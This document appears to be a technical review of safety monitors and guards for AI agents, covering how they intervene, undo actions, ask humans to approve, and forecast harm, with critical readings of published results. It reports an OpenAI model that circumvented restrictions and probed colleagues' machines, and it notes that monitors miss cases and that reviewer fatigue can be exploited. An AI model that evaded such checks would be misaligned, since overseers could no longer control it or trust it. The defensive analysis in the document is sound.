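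Wu and colleagues also tried giving the approver a prediction of the command's effects. The prediction reduced harm but not false blocks, whereas a report of the observed effects reduced both. However, the system can observe effects this way only when it can reverse the action. Caper cuts off the network during the trial run, so it can't show the effects of sending an email or making a bank transfer.

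### Whole-run monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that checks on single actions weren't enough during limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model kept looking for a way forward where earlier models had stopped, and some runs led to outcomes that nobody would have approved, although each step could look acceptable. OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole run so far and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

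OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a few situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more misaligned actions" and that the ones they missed were of low severity. It doesn't give the number of cases, the recall or the false-alarm rate. In one missed case, an agent tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason, which some companies would consider more than a minor incident.

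OpenAI built the safeguards in response to the same incidents it replayed, so the replay doesn't show how well they would handle new ones. OpenAI also acknowledges that the agent might not repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay. The company says it has seen no serious circumvention in the weeks since it restored access, but it wouldn't know about a violation that both the monitor and the staff missed. It describes the first version as deliberately cautious and says it is still reducing unnecessary interruptions, which suggests that false alarms were a problem. OpenAI mentions no outside check of the monitor in the post.

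OpenAI also reviews the work of its internal coding agents afterwards. According to a summary on the site AI Blogpost, the review system reads the agents' reasoning and actions, and finishes within 30 minutes of the end of an interaction. It therefore can't stop a harmful sequence it uncovers, but it can help prevent the next one.

In August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had moved "a lot of compute" to new monitoring systems, the newsletter thezvi reports. But according to its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes, OpenAI relies mainly on the model's own alignment in a large public release and values monitoring chiefly for making misbehaviour more visible.

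## What should happen after an alarm?

An alarm prevents nothing until software or a person acts on it, and results can vary widely depending on the response. At its strictest setting, ProbGuard left 2.6% of household runs unsafe when it stopped the agent and 14% when it re-prompted the agent, but the re-prompted agent completed more than four times as many tasks.

### One alarm, six responses

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up space on a company server, and nobody has mentioned that auditors may want last year's logs:

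`check_disk()` → `pause_logging()` → `delete_files("logs/2025")`

The monitor raises an alarm on the third call before it runs.

| Response | Effect on this run | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The old logs survive, but the disk stays full and logging stays paused | A way to leave the server in working order |
| Warn the agent | The guard holds the deletion and explains that auditors may need the logs | A reason the agent can act on |
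| Undo the last step | Logging resumes, but events during the pause are missing from the record | A saved earlier state and permission to restore it |
| Replan | The agent compresses the logs or moves them to cheaper storage | A safer route to the user's goal |
| Remove a tool | The agent loses `delete_files` and has to use its other tools | No other tool that can delete files, such as a command line |
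| Ask a person | An administrator approves or refuses the deletion | Somebody who is available and knows how long the company must keep logs |

A guard can combine these responses, as SafePred does when it suggests an alternative and the agent revises its plan. The guards in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) block a faulty call, explain the problem and let the agent try again. After a set number of failed attempts, they alert a person and pass on the full history. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's auto mode, the agent receives the reason for a block and an instruction not to look for a way around it. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user takes over, or the run ends if no user is present.

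Stopping is the hardest response for an agent to evade, but it can leave work half finished, as with the paused logging here. Mou and colleagues found that ending a run when a guard detected an attack noticeably reduced the completion of harmless tasks, while giving the guard's feedback to the agent improved both safety and completion.

A warning can save the logs only if the guard also keeps the call from running. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to explain to the agent why a call was blocked. The guard blocked forbidden calls by five Qwen models on customer service tasks. It returned either a bare notice that the call had not run or an explanation that named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange". Agents later recovered 48 blocked actions with the explanation, compared with 34 with the bare notice. Task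 success was 68.9% with the bare notice, 70.9% with the explanation and 72.7% without a guard. Four of the five models did better with the explanation, but the largest did worse.

Agents can also give up too easily after a block. *AgentGuard: Learning Execution Guardrails from Anomalous Coding-Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a different system from Koohestani's AgentGuard. In 55 of 300 runs, the coding agent did less useful work with the guard than without it. The paper links this to agents abandoning tasks they could have continued safely.

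Removing a tool interferes with a task if the task needs that tool. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues withheld all permission to change data. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom part of the test, where the harmless tasks required no changes, completion stayed the same. SafeMCP hides only the tools that have become dangerous, so it should interfere with fewer harmless tasks, provided the guard identifies those tools correctly.

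### When a step can't be undone

Undoing is straightforward for a guard that acts before the deletion. If the alarm comes after it, everything depends on what still exists. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

- A full record of the earlier state exists. A list of the deleted files' names is not enough.
- The agent already has the authority to put that state back. A backup that only another department can open doesn't count.
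- Nobody outside has seen the change, received it or acted on it. If the company has already told the auditors that the logs don't exist, restoring the files doesn't take back the answer.

An email to an outsider fails the third condition once it arrives, even if the agent deletes its own copy. A bank transfer may be refunded, but a refund compensates for the transfer rather than undoing it, and the recipient has to cooperate.

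Restoring an old state can also destroy newer work. Suppose the agent damaged a log file that the server was still using. Putting back yesterday's copy would erase today's entries. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files that somebody else had edited after the agent. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit. A program that merged the versions kept both sets of changes when they were in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits unresolved.

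Irreversible actions may be common among the tools that agents use. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes and put 115 of the 203 that do more than read into the least reversible class. These ratings are drafts made with AI help. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them, also with AI help, he agreed with 75 and rated the actions of 67 tools as harder to undo than the draft had.

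The agent's own record has to match the restored world. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always cut back an agent's context but can reverse only some of the agent's outside effects. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) proposes separating lessons from claims about the present. For example, after an undo restores logging, the agent should keep the lesson that auditors need the logs but drop the claim that logging is paused. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

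### The Intervention Paradox

Even when undoing works perfectly, interrupting an agent can make it fail a task it would have completed. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Intervention Paradox*. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict from an unfinished run whether the agent would fail its task. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on held-out tasks.

When the critic put the chance of failure above 60%, the system either undid the agent's latest action and let the agent try again, or let the action stand and added a warning to the agent's context. The researchers tested both responses with the critic's original probabilities and with recalibrated ones, which made four variants. The system could intervene up to three times per run.

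The tests used three agents, built on Qwen-3-8B, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1, and three benchmarks. HotPotQA has questions that require several facts, GAIA has general assistant tasks, and ALFWorld has household tasks in a simulator. The critic was not trained on ALFWorld. Each cell shows the success rate of the agent alone, followed by the range across the four variants.

| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
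|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

Even with the best variant, MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld. The test could reliably detect only gains of about four points or more, and the paper treats this one as evidence only of the effect's direction.

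### When intervention raises task success

Vasudev and colleagues explain these results by comparing each task's outcome with and without the critic. They define three rates:

- p is the share of tasks that the agent fails on its own.
- r, the recovery rate, is the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes.
- d, the disruption rate, is the share of the agent's own successes that intervention turns into failures.

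Out of N tasks, the agent alone fails N·p, and intervention rescues N·p·r of them. It succeeds on N·(1 − p), and intervention spoils N·(1 − p)·d of those. Subtracting the spoiled tasks from the rescued ones and dividing by N gives

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d

The two effects cancel when p·r = (1 − p)·d, which rearranges to p·(r + d) = d. The break-even failure rate is therefore

p* = d / (r + d)

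Intervention raises the success rate only if the agent's failure rate is above the break-even rate. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen-3-8B failed 42 without intervention. Intervention rescued 7 of those failures (r = 17%) but spoiled 11 of the 58 successes (d = 19%), which puts the break-even rate at 53%. The agent's 42% failure rate was below that, so intervention lowered its success rate from 58% to 54%.

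For ALFWorld, the researchers first ran a pilot on 50 tasks. Qwen-3-8B failed about 89%, r was 12% and d was 56%. The break-even rate is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, so intervention should help. With the unrounded failure rate of 89.3%, the formula gives

0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047

or a gain of 4.7 points, which matches the pilot's result.

The paper says that d/r is below 1 in every ALFWorld case without a loss, but its own rates give 0.56/0.12, or about 4.7. The claim probably refers to task counts instead. The pilot's percentages fit three runs of the 50 tasks in which intervention rescued 16 of 134 failures and spoiled 9 of 16 successes, and the ratio of spoiled to rescued tasks is then 9/16, which is below 1. The paper generally advises against intervention when d/r exceeds 1, so calculating d/r from the rates would count against intervention in the one setting where it produced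 a clear gain.

An appendix table of recoveries and disruptions on HotPotQA and GAIA is also unreliable. Its counts imply that GLM-4.7 gained 14 points across the two benchmarks, but the main results show no gain on either.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running a similar pilot before switching on a critic. They suggest running 50 to 100 tasks with and without it, estimating the three rates, and going ahead only if p is comfortably above p*. On ALFWorld, the pilot predicted the direction of the result but not its size. In the full test of 202 tasks, the agent failed 94.2% of the time. With the pilot's r and d, the formula predicts a gain of 8 points, but undoing the last action gained only 1 to 2. A pilot also gives an imprecise estimate of the disruption rate when the agent rarely succeeds. With 9 disruptions in 16 successes, the true rate could plausibly be between about 33% and 77%.

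### Why the accurate critic did harm

Despite its high AUROC, the critic raised many false alarms at the chosen threshold. In the HotPotQA example above, it used all three interventions on 78 of the 100 tasks, although the agent alone would have failed only 42. The agent would therefore have solved at least 36 of the interrupted tasks without help.

Qwen-3-8B did worse on HotPotQA with the critic than without it at every threshold from 0.4 to 0.9. Intervening equally often but at random gave 49% success, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold.

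All the HotPotQA losses that the researchers traced came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. For example, when asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, the agent immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic interrupted, the agent began to search, the search set off more alarms, and the run ended without an answer. MiniMax-M2.1 left 46.1% of the HotPotQA questions unanswered with the critic, up from 3.3% without it.

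More detailed feedback didn't reliably help either. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation to replace the standard warning, success rose from 49.7% to 54.0% for Qwen-3-8B but fell from 36.7% to 24.7% for MiniMax-M2.1.

A critic that predicted failures perfectly would never disrupt a successful run, so d would be zero and the gain would be p·r. On HotPotQA, this maximum gain was 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. Running each task twice and always choosing the better result would gain 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, respectively. That works for answering questions, but if an agent deletes a server's logs in one run, choosing the other run's result doesn't restore them, unless each run has its own isolated copy of the server.

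The study tested only two simple interventions, so a more selective system might do better. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) continues runs from the same point with and without a recovery step, then trains a program on the paired outcomes to decide when to take that step. For Qwen3-14B, the success rate rose from 70.33% to 73.33%, and the program did not intervene in any run without an inserted error. *When to Intervene?* (2026) predicts which mistakes an agent will correct by itself, so that outside help can go to the others.

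*Wink* (2026) reports that coding agents recovered in 90.93% of the runs that received a single correction, as judged by a language model. This rate isn't directly comparable to the much lower 12% on ALFWorld because the two figures measure different things. Some of Wink's agents might have recovered without the correction, and the rate doesn't measure how often a needless correction would spoil a run that was otherwise successful.

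### A threshold that counts harm

Vasudev and colleagues measured only task success. Stopping an agent can only lower the success rate, because a stopped run counts as a failure even if it would have succeeded. Stopping may still be right for a safety guard when the agent is about to delete the only copy of the logs.

A guard of this kind needs a threshold that depends on the harm a violation would cause. The derivation below is original to this reference and is not a published result. Let q be the probability of a violation if nobody intervenes, H the loss from a violation, C the loss from a needless intervention, and e the share of violations that an intervention prevents.

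| | A violation was coming (probability q) | No violation was coming (probability 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| Don't intervene | H | 0 |
| Intervene | (1 − e)·H | C |

The expected cost of doing nothing is q·H, and the expected cost of intervening is q·(1 − e)·H + (1 − q)·C. Intervening is cheaper when q·e·H > (1 − q)·C, that is, when

q > C / (C + e·H)

Suppose a violation is 50 times as bad as a needless intervention, and intervening averts 65% of violations, roughly what ProbGuard achieved by re-prompting. The threshold probability for intervening is then 1/(1 + 0.65 × 50), or about 3%. It would be 13% if a violation were 10 times as bad, and 0.3% if it were 500 times as bad.

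With a threshold of 3%, most alarms just above it will be false, which is acceptable only if a needless intervention does little harm. Suppose that stopping the run prevents 94% of violations, but a needless stop does ten times as much harm as a needless warning. With the other figures unchanged, a warning is better when the probability of a violation is between 3% and about 38%, and stopping is better above that.

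The formula assumes that an intervention never causes a violation, but a warned agent may do something worse, such as deleting the backups to make room for the logs. If this happens in 1% of the runs that would otherwise have been safe, the expected loss from a needless warning rises from C to C + 0.01H, and the threshold rises from 3% to 4.4%.

The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, because it compares the monitor's score with a ratio of real costs. If the monitor's score were half the true risk, the guard would let a run with a 5% risk continue. The critic in *The Intervention Paradox* would be unusable here because, even after recalibration, its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 13 to 15 percentage points on average.

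*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides when an assistant should offer unrequested help. The system can err by annoying the user or by missing a chance to help. When its probabilities were uncalibrated, a threshold calculated from the harm of each error performed worse than a fixed threshold of 0.5, with an F1 of 47% compared with 81%.

Checking calibration near 3% takes a lot of data. If 100 runs receive a score of 3% and three end in a violation, the true rate could be from about 1% to 8.5%.

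### The price of asking a person

A person can have information that the monitor lacks, such as how long the company must keep its logs. But people pay less attention as requests pile up. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests for single actions. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that people look harder at a whole plan.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands provides better evidence. The testers' rejection rate was 13.6% overall and about 5% after 50 prompts. If e in the formula is the overall rate and a violation is still 50 times as bad as a needless request, asking is worthwhile only above a risk of about 13%. With the rate after 50 prompts, the threshold rises to 29%, so each extra request can make later ones less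 useful.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, both describe approval fatigue as a core weakness of such controls.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation of 125 coding-agent actions to estimate when extra review requests start to let more dangerous actions through. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to a minimum of 20%. Sending 64% of the actions to this reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending all of them let 57% through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has yet fitted to real reviewers of agent actions. An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many routine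 requests.

The information in the request matters too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send `report.csv`, which it built from the raw invoices. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks harmless. The researchers showed requests like this to 80 volunteers, divided equally among four designs. Half of the requests were unsafe.

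| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's restrictions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, first the exact arguments and then the user's restrictions and the log. It is uncertain whether the last design works better than the log. The adjusted estimate is 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. For the server, the request "Delete logs/2025?" would be better if it added that no other copy exists and that the user asked only for more space. Reviewers may still stop reading requests in daily use,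 where unsafe ones are much rarer than in the study.

Choosing when to check can also save effort. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculated when to ask users to confirm an agent's progress, balancing the time each check takes against the work of repairing errors found late. Compared with a single check at the end, their schedule cut task time by 13.54%, and 39 of 48 participants preferred it. The study measured time spent correcting mistakes, but an irreversible action, such as deleting the logs, has to be checked beforehand even if that slows the task.

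Software can also handle the clear cases alone. Hossain and colleagues tested a guard that tracks where each file's contents came from and blocks an action if it breaks the user's restrictions or if the record is incomplete. With one agent, the guard cut unsafe runs from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless runs fell from 104 to 100. When part of the record was missing, blocking every uncertain case reduced the completion rate for harmless tasks to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending those cases to a person with a note of what is missing, but haven't tested this.

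## Does forecasting make agents safer than checking each action?

An alarm can stop an agent from finishing the user's task, whether it comes from a forecast or from a check on the proposed action. Forecasting also takes extra computation, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents harm that the check would miss, or prevents the same harm while leaving fewer tasks unfinished. Few studies compare the two directly. Some of the results most favourable to forecasting come from SafePred, the guard that uses a language model to predict the immediate and long-term effects of each action.

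### SafePred against reactive guards

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred against three other defenses on 100 computer tasks from OS-Harm and on WASP, where an agent works on GitHub or Reddit pages that contain an attacker's instructions. The WASP percentages are consistent with a set of 84 tasks. GPT-4o was the agent in every run. Generic Defense and Rule-Traversed only changed the agent's instructions, the first by adding general safety advice and the second by adding the written safety policies. HarmonyGuard is a separate reactive guard that checks the agent's output against the policies and sends back corrections.

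| Guard | OS-Harm: tasks with a violation | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: tasks with a violation | WASP: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 22% | 45.2% | 63.1% |
| Generic Defense | 5% | 16% | 22.6% | 54.8% |
| Rule-Traversed | 8% | 17% | 10.7% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 7% | 24% | 7.1% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 1% | 35% | 2.4% | 97.6% |

On both benchmarks, SafePred had the fewest violations and the most completed tasks. HarmonyGuard may have done worse on WASP than the table shows, because its violation rates on the four parts of the benchmark average 9.5%, while the paper gives a total of 7.1%.

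The counts behind these percentages are small. On OS-Harm, the agent committed violations in seven tasks with HarmonyGuard and in one with SafePred. If the two guards were equally safe, a gap at least that large would occur by chance in about one comparison in 15. Adding WASP brings the totals to at least 13 and 3, a gap that would occur by chance in only about one comparison in 50.

WASP provides little evidence about foresight, though. Chen and colleagues class all its attacks as short-term risks, because the hostile instruction is already on the page and a guard can catch the agent obeying it by checking the proposed action. The only delayed harms are in 44 of the OS-Harm tasks. The next table breaks down the OS-Harm results as task counts. SafePred's long-term completion count is its total minus its short-term count, because the paper's long-term row repeats the figures for all 100 tasks.

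| Guard | Short-term risk (56 tasks): violations | Short-term risk: completed | Long-term risk (44 tasks): violations | Long-term risk: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 | 3 | 10 |
| Generic Defense | 5 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Rule-Traversed | 5 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| HarmonyGuard | 4 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| SafePred | 1 | 24 | 0 | 11 |

On long-term risks, SafePred had no violations and HarmonyGuard had three. A difference of three would arise by chance in about one in four comparisons. Generic Defense, which does not forecast, also had no violations, but the agent using it finished only one task in 44.

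The guards differ more clearly in task completion. The agent's long-term completions fell from 10 to 3 with HarmonyGuard, the reactive guard, but were 11 with SafePred. On these tasks, SafePred's main advantage was that it interfered less with the agent's work, and the tests don't establish that it predicted more harm.

### Advantages other than the forecast

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred and HarmonyGuard with the same agent and ran both on Qwen3-Max. They drew SafePred's policies from the papers that introduced the benchmarks and ran HarmonyGuard in its default configuration. They don't say whether HarmonyGuard had the same policies or as many chances to correct an action.

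SafePred also benefited from two features that have little to do with predicting harm. One is its rule that every action must serve the user's task. In one run, the agent had to create a "Favorites" folder on the browser's bookmarks bar and kept reopening the same dialog. SafePred flagged the repetition as a breach of that rule and suggested looking in the bookmark manager instead, which helped the agent finish. But the loop was visible in the agent's past steps, so a reactive guard that reads those steps could have caught it too.

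The other aid is revising the agent's plan after an alarm. When Chen and colleagues removed it, the agent committed three violations in the 44 long-term tasks and completed nine of the tasks. Removing the long-term forecast instead gave almost the same result. A reactive guard that could also revise the plan might therefore close much of the gap.

In another test, each guard read WASP runs and labelled every step as safe or unsafe. The runs were already recorded, so the agents could not retry or replan. This test added the guards GuardAgent and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the latter a language model that classifies text according to a written policy.

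| Guard | Steps labelled correctly | Safe steps flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 78.9% | 6.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.4% | 2.5% |
| HarmonyGuard | 89.5% | 5.2% |
| SafePred | 90.6% | 4.5% |

SafePred is only about one percentage point more accurate than the two best reactive guards, and one of them, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, raised fewer false alarms. If errors were independent across steps, SafePred would raise at least one false alarm in 60% of safe 20-step runs, compared with 40% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On WASP, the agent's task completion rate was 21 percentage points higher with SafePred than with HarmonyGuard. The small difference in accuracy suggests that much of this gain came from better feedback and replanning rather than better judgement of single steps.

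The choice of world model also matters. With four of the six that Chen and colleagues tried, the agent avoided violations in 92% to 94% of OS-Harm tasks, about the same as with HarmonyGuard (93%). However, they didn't test HarmonyGuard with those models. Total token use per task, including the agent's own, was about 248,000 with SafePred and Qwen3-Max, compared with 159,000 with HarmonyGuard, but the time per task was nearly identical.

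### The same agent with and without forecasts

Zhao and colleagues compared three settings that differ in how much influence a forecast has over the agent. In the first, the agent has no forecast and relies on its own judgement. In the second, it may ask a world model about the risk, but it decides for itself what to do with the answer. In the third, a guard forecasts the consequences of the proposed action and can block it. For example, if the guard blocks the agent from publishing a summary report that still contains people's names, the agent has to propose something else, such as a version without the names, and the guard checks that too.

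The experiments covered four agents, and in the main comparison each agent's own model also served as its world model. HarnessAudit uses digital office tasks and limits which tools and files an agent may use and where information may go. Its safety score starts at 100 and falls as the agent breaks those limits, while its completion score gives partial credit. IS-Bench uses household tasks in a simulator and counts a run as a safe success only if the agent finishes the task and passes the benchmark's safety checks.

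Each cell gives the result without a forecast, with an optional forecast and with a forecast that can block.

| Agent | Office work: safety score | Office work: completion score | Household: safe success | Household: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 73.4 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 84.4 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 24.2% → 22.4% | 77.6% → 77.6% → 77.6% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 70.1 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 20.0% → 33.0% | 96.2% → 96.8% → 92.6% |
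| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 62.5 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 84.2 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 28.9% → 21.2% | 98.7% → 96.6% → 94.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 75.1 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 83.3 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 22.0% → 26.0% | 97.5% → 95.0% → 94.0% |

In office work, blocking raised the safety score of all four agents, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. It also lowered completion for two of them, by 8.4 points for GLM-5.3-Flash and 4.7 for GPT-5.6-Terra. Zhao and colleagues conclude that giving forecasts more influence doesn't steadily improve safety. They are right, because the optional forecast lowered two of the four safety scores, but the blocking guard did work in this environment.

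Zhao and colleagues scored Qwen3.5-27B without forecasts three times, as the baseline for three different world models, and got 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8. That 2-point spread gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary by chance, and Gemini-3.7-Flash's gain of 2.7 points is only slightly larger. Blocking raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 8.3 points when it used its own forecasts, but by only 2.7 with forecasts from Gemini-3.7-Flash and 3.7 with forecasts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The optional forecast lowered Qwen3.5-27B's safety score with all three predictors.

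The household results are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the optional forecast there, yet its rate of safe success fell from 27.5% to 22.0%. The forecasts can't have caused that drop, so it must come from chance, from differences in which tasks counted, or from the presence of an extra tool in the agent's instructions. Blocking changed the rate by less than two points for GPT-5.6-Terra and Qwen3.5-27B, so we can learn very little from those changes.

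Gemini-3.7-Flash's large gain, from 20.4% to 33.0%, may come from scoring fewer tasks. If the agent ran each task once, the only counts that match these percentages are 32 safe successes in 157 scored tasks without a forecast and 31 in 94 with blocking. The gain is real only if the 63 missing tasks were no harder than the rest.

Blocking raised average token use per task from about 135,000 to 850,000 in office work (6.3 times as many) and from 45,000 to 141,000 in the household environment (3.2 times). The increase comes from the forecasts, the history and rules repeated in each forecast's input, and the agent's revised proposals.

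### Why optional forecasts did so little

In office work, the agents consulted the forecast in 25% to 47% of runs. They then changed their next action in 88% to 95% of the recorded cases, but Zhao and colleagues report unsafe-to-safe correction rates of only 0% to 20%. In the household tasks, no agent consulted the forecast in more than 16% of runs.

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on world models as planning tools, found much the same. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, agents may rarely call the simulation or misread its result, and forcing them to use it does not consistently help.

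One office run shows how an agent can treat a forecast as permission for a decision it has already made. The agent drafted a compliance report and queried the world model about the risk before filing it. The world model predicted no violation, so the agent filed the draft unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

A guard that can block actions based on a forecast can fail too. In a household run, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The forecast correctly identified the danger, and the guard blocked the action and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator didn't allow it to. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model's forecast still included the live strip but put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, so the guard let the action through. The run failed both the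 safety check and the task.

### Forecasts further ahead

Zhao and colleagues also tested the forecasts themselves on recorded runs, using seven prediction models. The office forecasts covered up to six actions and the household forecasts up to three, counting the proposed action as the first. Suppose an agent's next four actions are:

`read_report()` → `draft_summary()` → `publish(summary_with_names)` → `confirm_status()`

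The correct labels are "safe", "safe", "risky" and "safe". A forecast at horizon 3 has to mark the publication as risky before the agent has read the report.

Several models missed many more risky actions beyond the first horizon, and they named the broken rule less often. Their overall accuracy sometimes stayed fairly stable, because most actions are safe. But Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agent environments, had fairly steady recall in direct forecasts, and some household forecasts improved again at later horizons.

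Part of the decline comes from the strictness of the test, which requires the model to predict the exact step of a violation. If the model predicts that the names will be published at horizon 4 instead of 3, the test counts one missed risk and one false alarm, even though knowing that the names will appear in public within the next few steps would be very useful to a guard. A score for predicting any violation within the next four actions would probably fall less.

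Chen and colleagues designed SafePred to avoid simulating a run step by step because errors can build up. Zhao and colleagues compared step-by-step simulation with direct forecasts and found that neither was consistently better. For Qwen3.5-27B in office work, with the full rules available, simulation was more accurate overall at horizon 6 but detected fewer of the risky actions.

If forecasts are most reliable for the agent's next action, the gains from blocking may come mostly from that step, which an ordinary check before execution also covers. Zhao and colleagues can't tell whether the gains depend on looking further ahead, because they compared forecasts only with no forecast, not with a reactive guard that checks each action. Their blocking setting combines a forecast, a veto and a chance to try again, and a simple action check with a veto and retries might have raised the scores just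 as much.

### Irrelevant and inverted forecasts

To find out whether the content of a forecast matters, Zhao and colleagues altered it before it reached the guard and the agent. A blocking forecast does two jobs, though. Its risk judgement tells the guard whether to block, and its explanation tells the agent what to change. Most of the alterations affected only the explanation:

| Version | What the agent reads | What the guard uses to block |
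|---|---|---|
| Normal | The original explanation | The original judgement |
| Empty | No explanation | The original judgement |
| Irrelevant | Text about something else | The original judgement |
| Filler | Text of similar length with no information about risk | The original judgement |
| Corrupt | The explanation with key words garbled | The original judgement |
| Inverted | The opposite explanation | The opposite judgement |
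| Sandbox | What happened when the action ran in a separate copy | A judgement based on that result |

With irrelevant text in place of the forecast's explanation, Qwen3.5-27B's safety score was 88.6, higher than the 85.1 it reached with normal forecasts. Zhao and colleagues take results like this as evidence that agents don't use the content of predictions faithfully. But the guard had the original judgement, so it could still stop actions that the world model rated as dangerous. The result shows that the safety score doesn't depend on a sensible explanation, but the forecast itself may still have been necessary.

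Even that reading needs some caution, because the empty, irrelevant and filler versions also removed the numerical risk score. A guard that normally compares this score with a limit may have blocked different actions when it had only a yes-or-no judgement.

The explanation did affect task completion. Qwen3.5-27B's completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9 when irrelevant text replaced the explanation, presumably because an agent that doesn't know why its action was refused has trouble finding an acceptable one. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored lower on both safety and completion when the explanation was empty, irrelevant or corrupt.

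Only the inverted version reversed the blocking decision, so that the guard stopped actions the world model classified as safe and allowed those it classified as dangerous.

| Agent | Normal forecast: safety, completion | Inverted forecast: safety, completion | Sandbox result: safety, completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1, 82.4 | 90.1, 13.7 | 84.7, 78.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.5, 77.3 | 87.4, 19.8 | 73.8, 78.6 |
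| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 72.2, 88.2 | 100.0, 4.7 | 82.4, 89.7 |

The inverted guard, which blocks harmless actions and allows harmful ones, produced the highest safety scores of the three, probably because it stopped the agent before it could do harm. If nine of an agent's ten actions are harmless, the guard blocks those nine and the agent never reaches the tenth. For example, the agent can't leak a file that the guard won't let it open. The safety score subtracts points for broken limits and gives none for work, so an agent that did nothing would score 100.

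This weakness also affects the main results. Blocking raised GLM-5.3-Flash's safety score by 10.1 points but lowered its completion score by 8.4 points, so some of the safety gain may reflect work it didn't do. The results for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini-3.7-Flash are better evidence because their completion scores barely changed.

The sandbox results suggest how much perfectly predicting an action's immediate effect would help. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, replacing the forecast with an observed result raised the safety score by 10.2 points and completion by 1.5 points. Safety barely changed for the other two agents. The sandbox shows only what the tested action does, so an agent can still pass every check and break a rule later in the run.

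Zhao and colleagues tested general language models as forecasters, so their results may not apply to systems trained to predict risk in agent runs, such as VANGUARD and DreamGuard.

### ProbGuard against AgentSpec

The current version of the ProbGuard paper compares ProbGuard with AgentSpec's fixed rules only on token use. The safety comparison is in the 2025 version by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, where re-prompting made the household robot safer than AgentSpec did. However, the robot completed about two fewer tasks for each additional unsafe run prevented.

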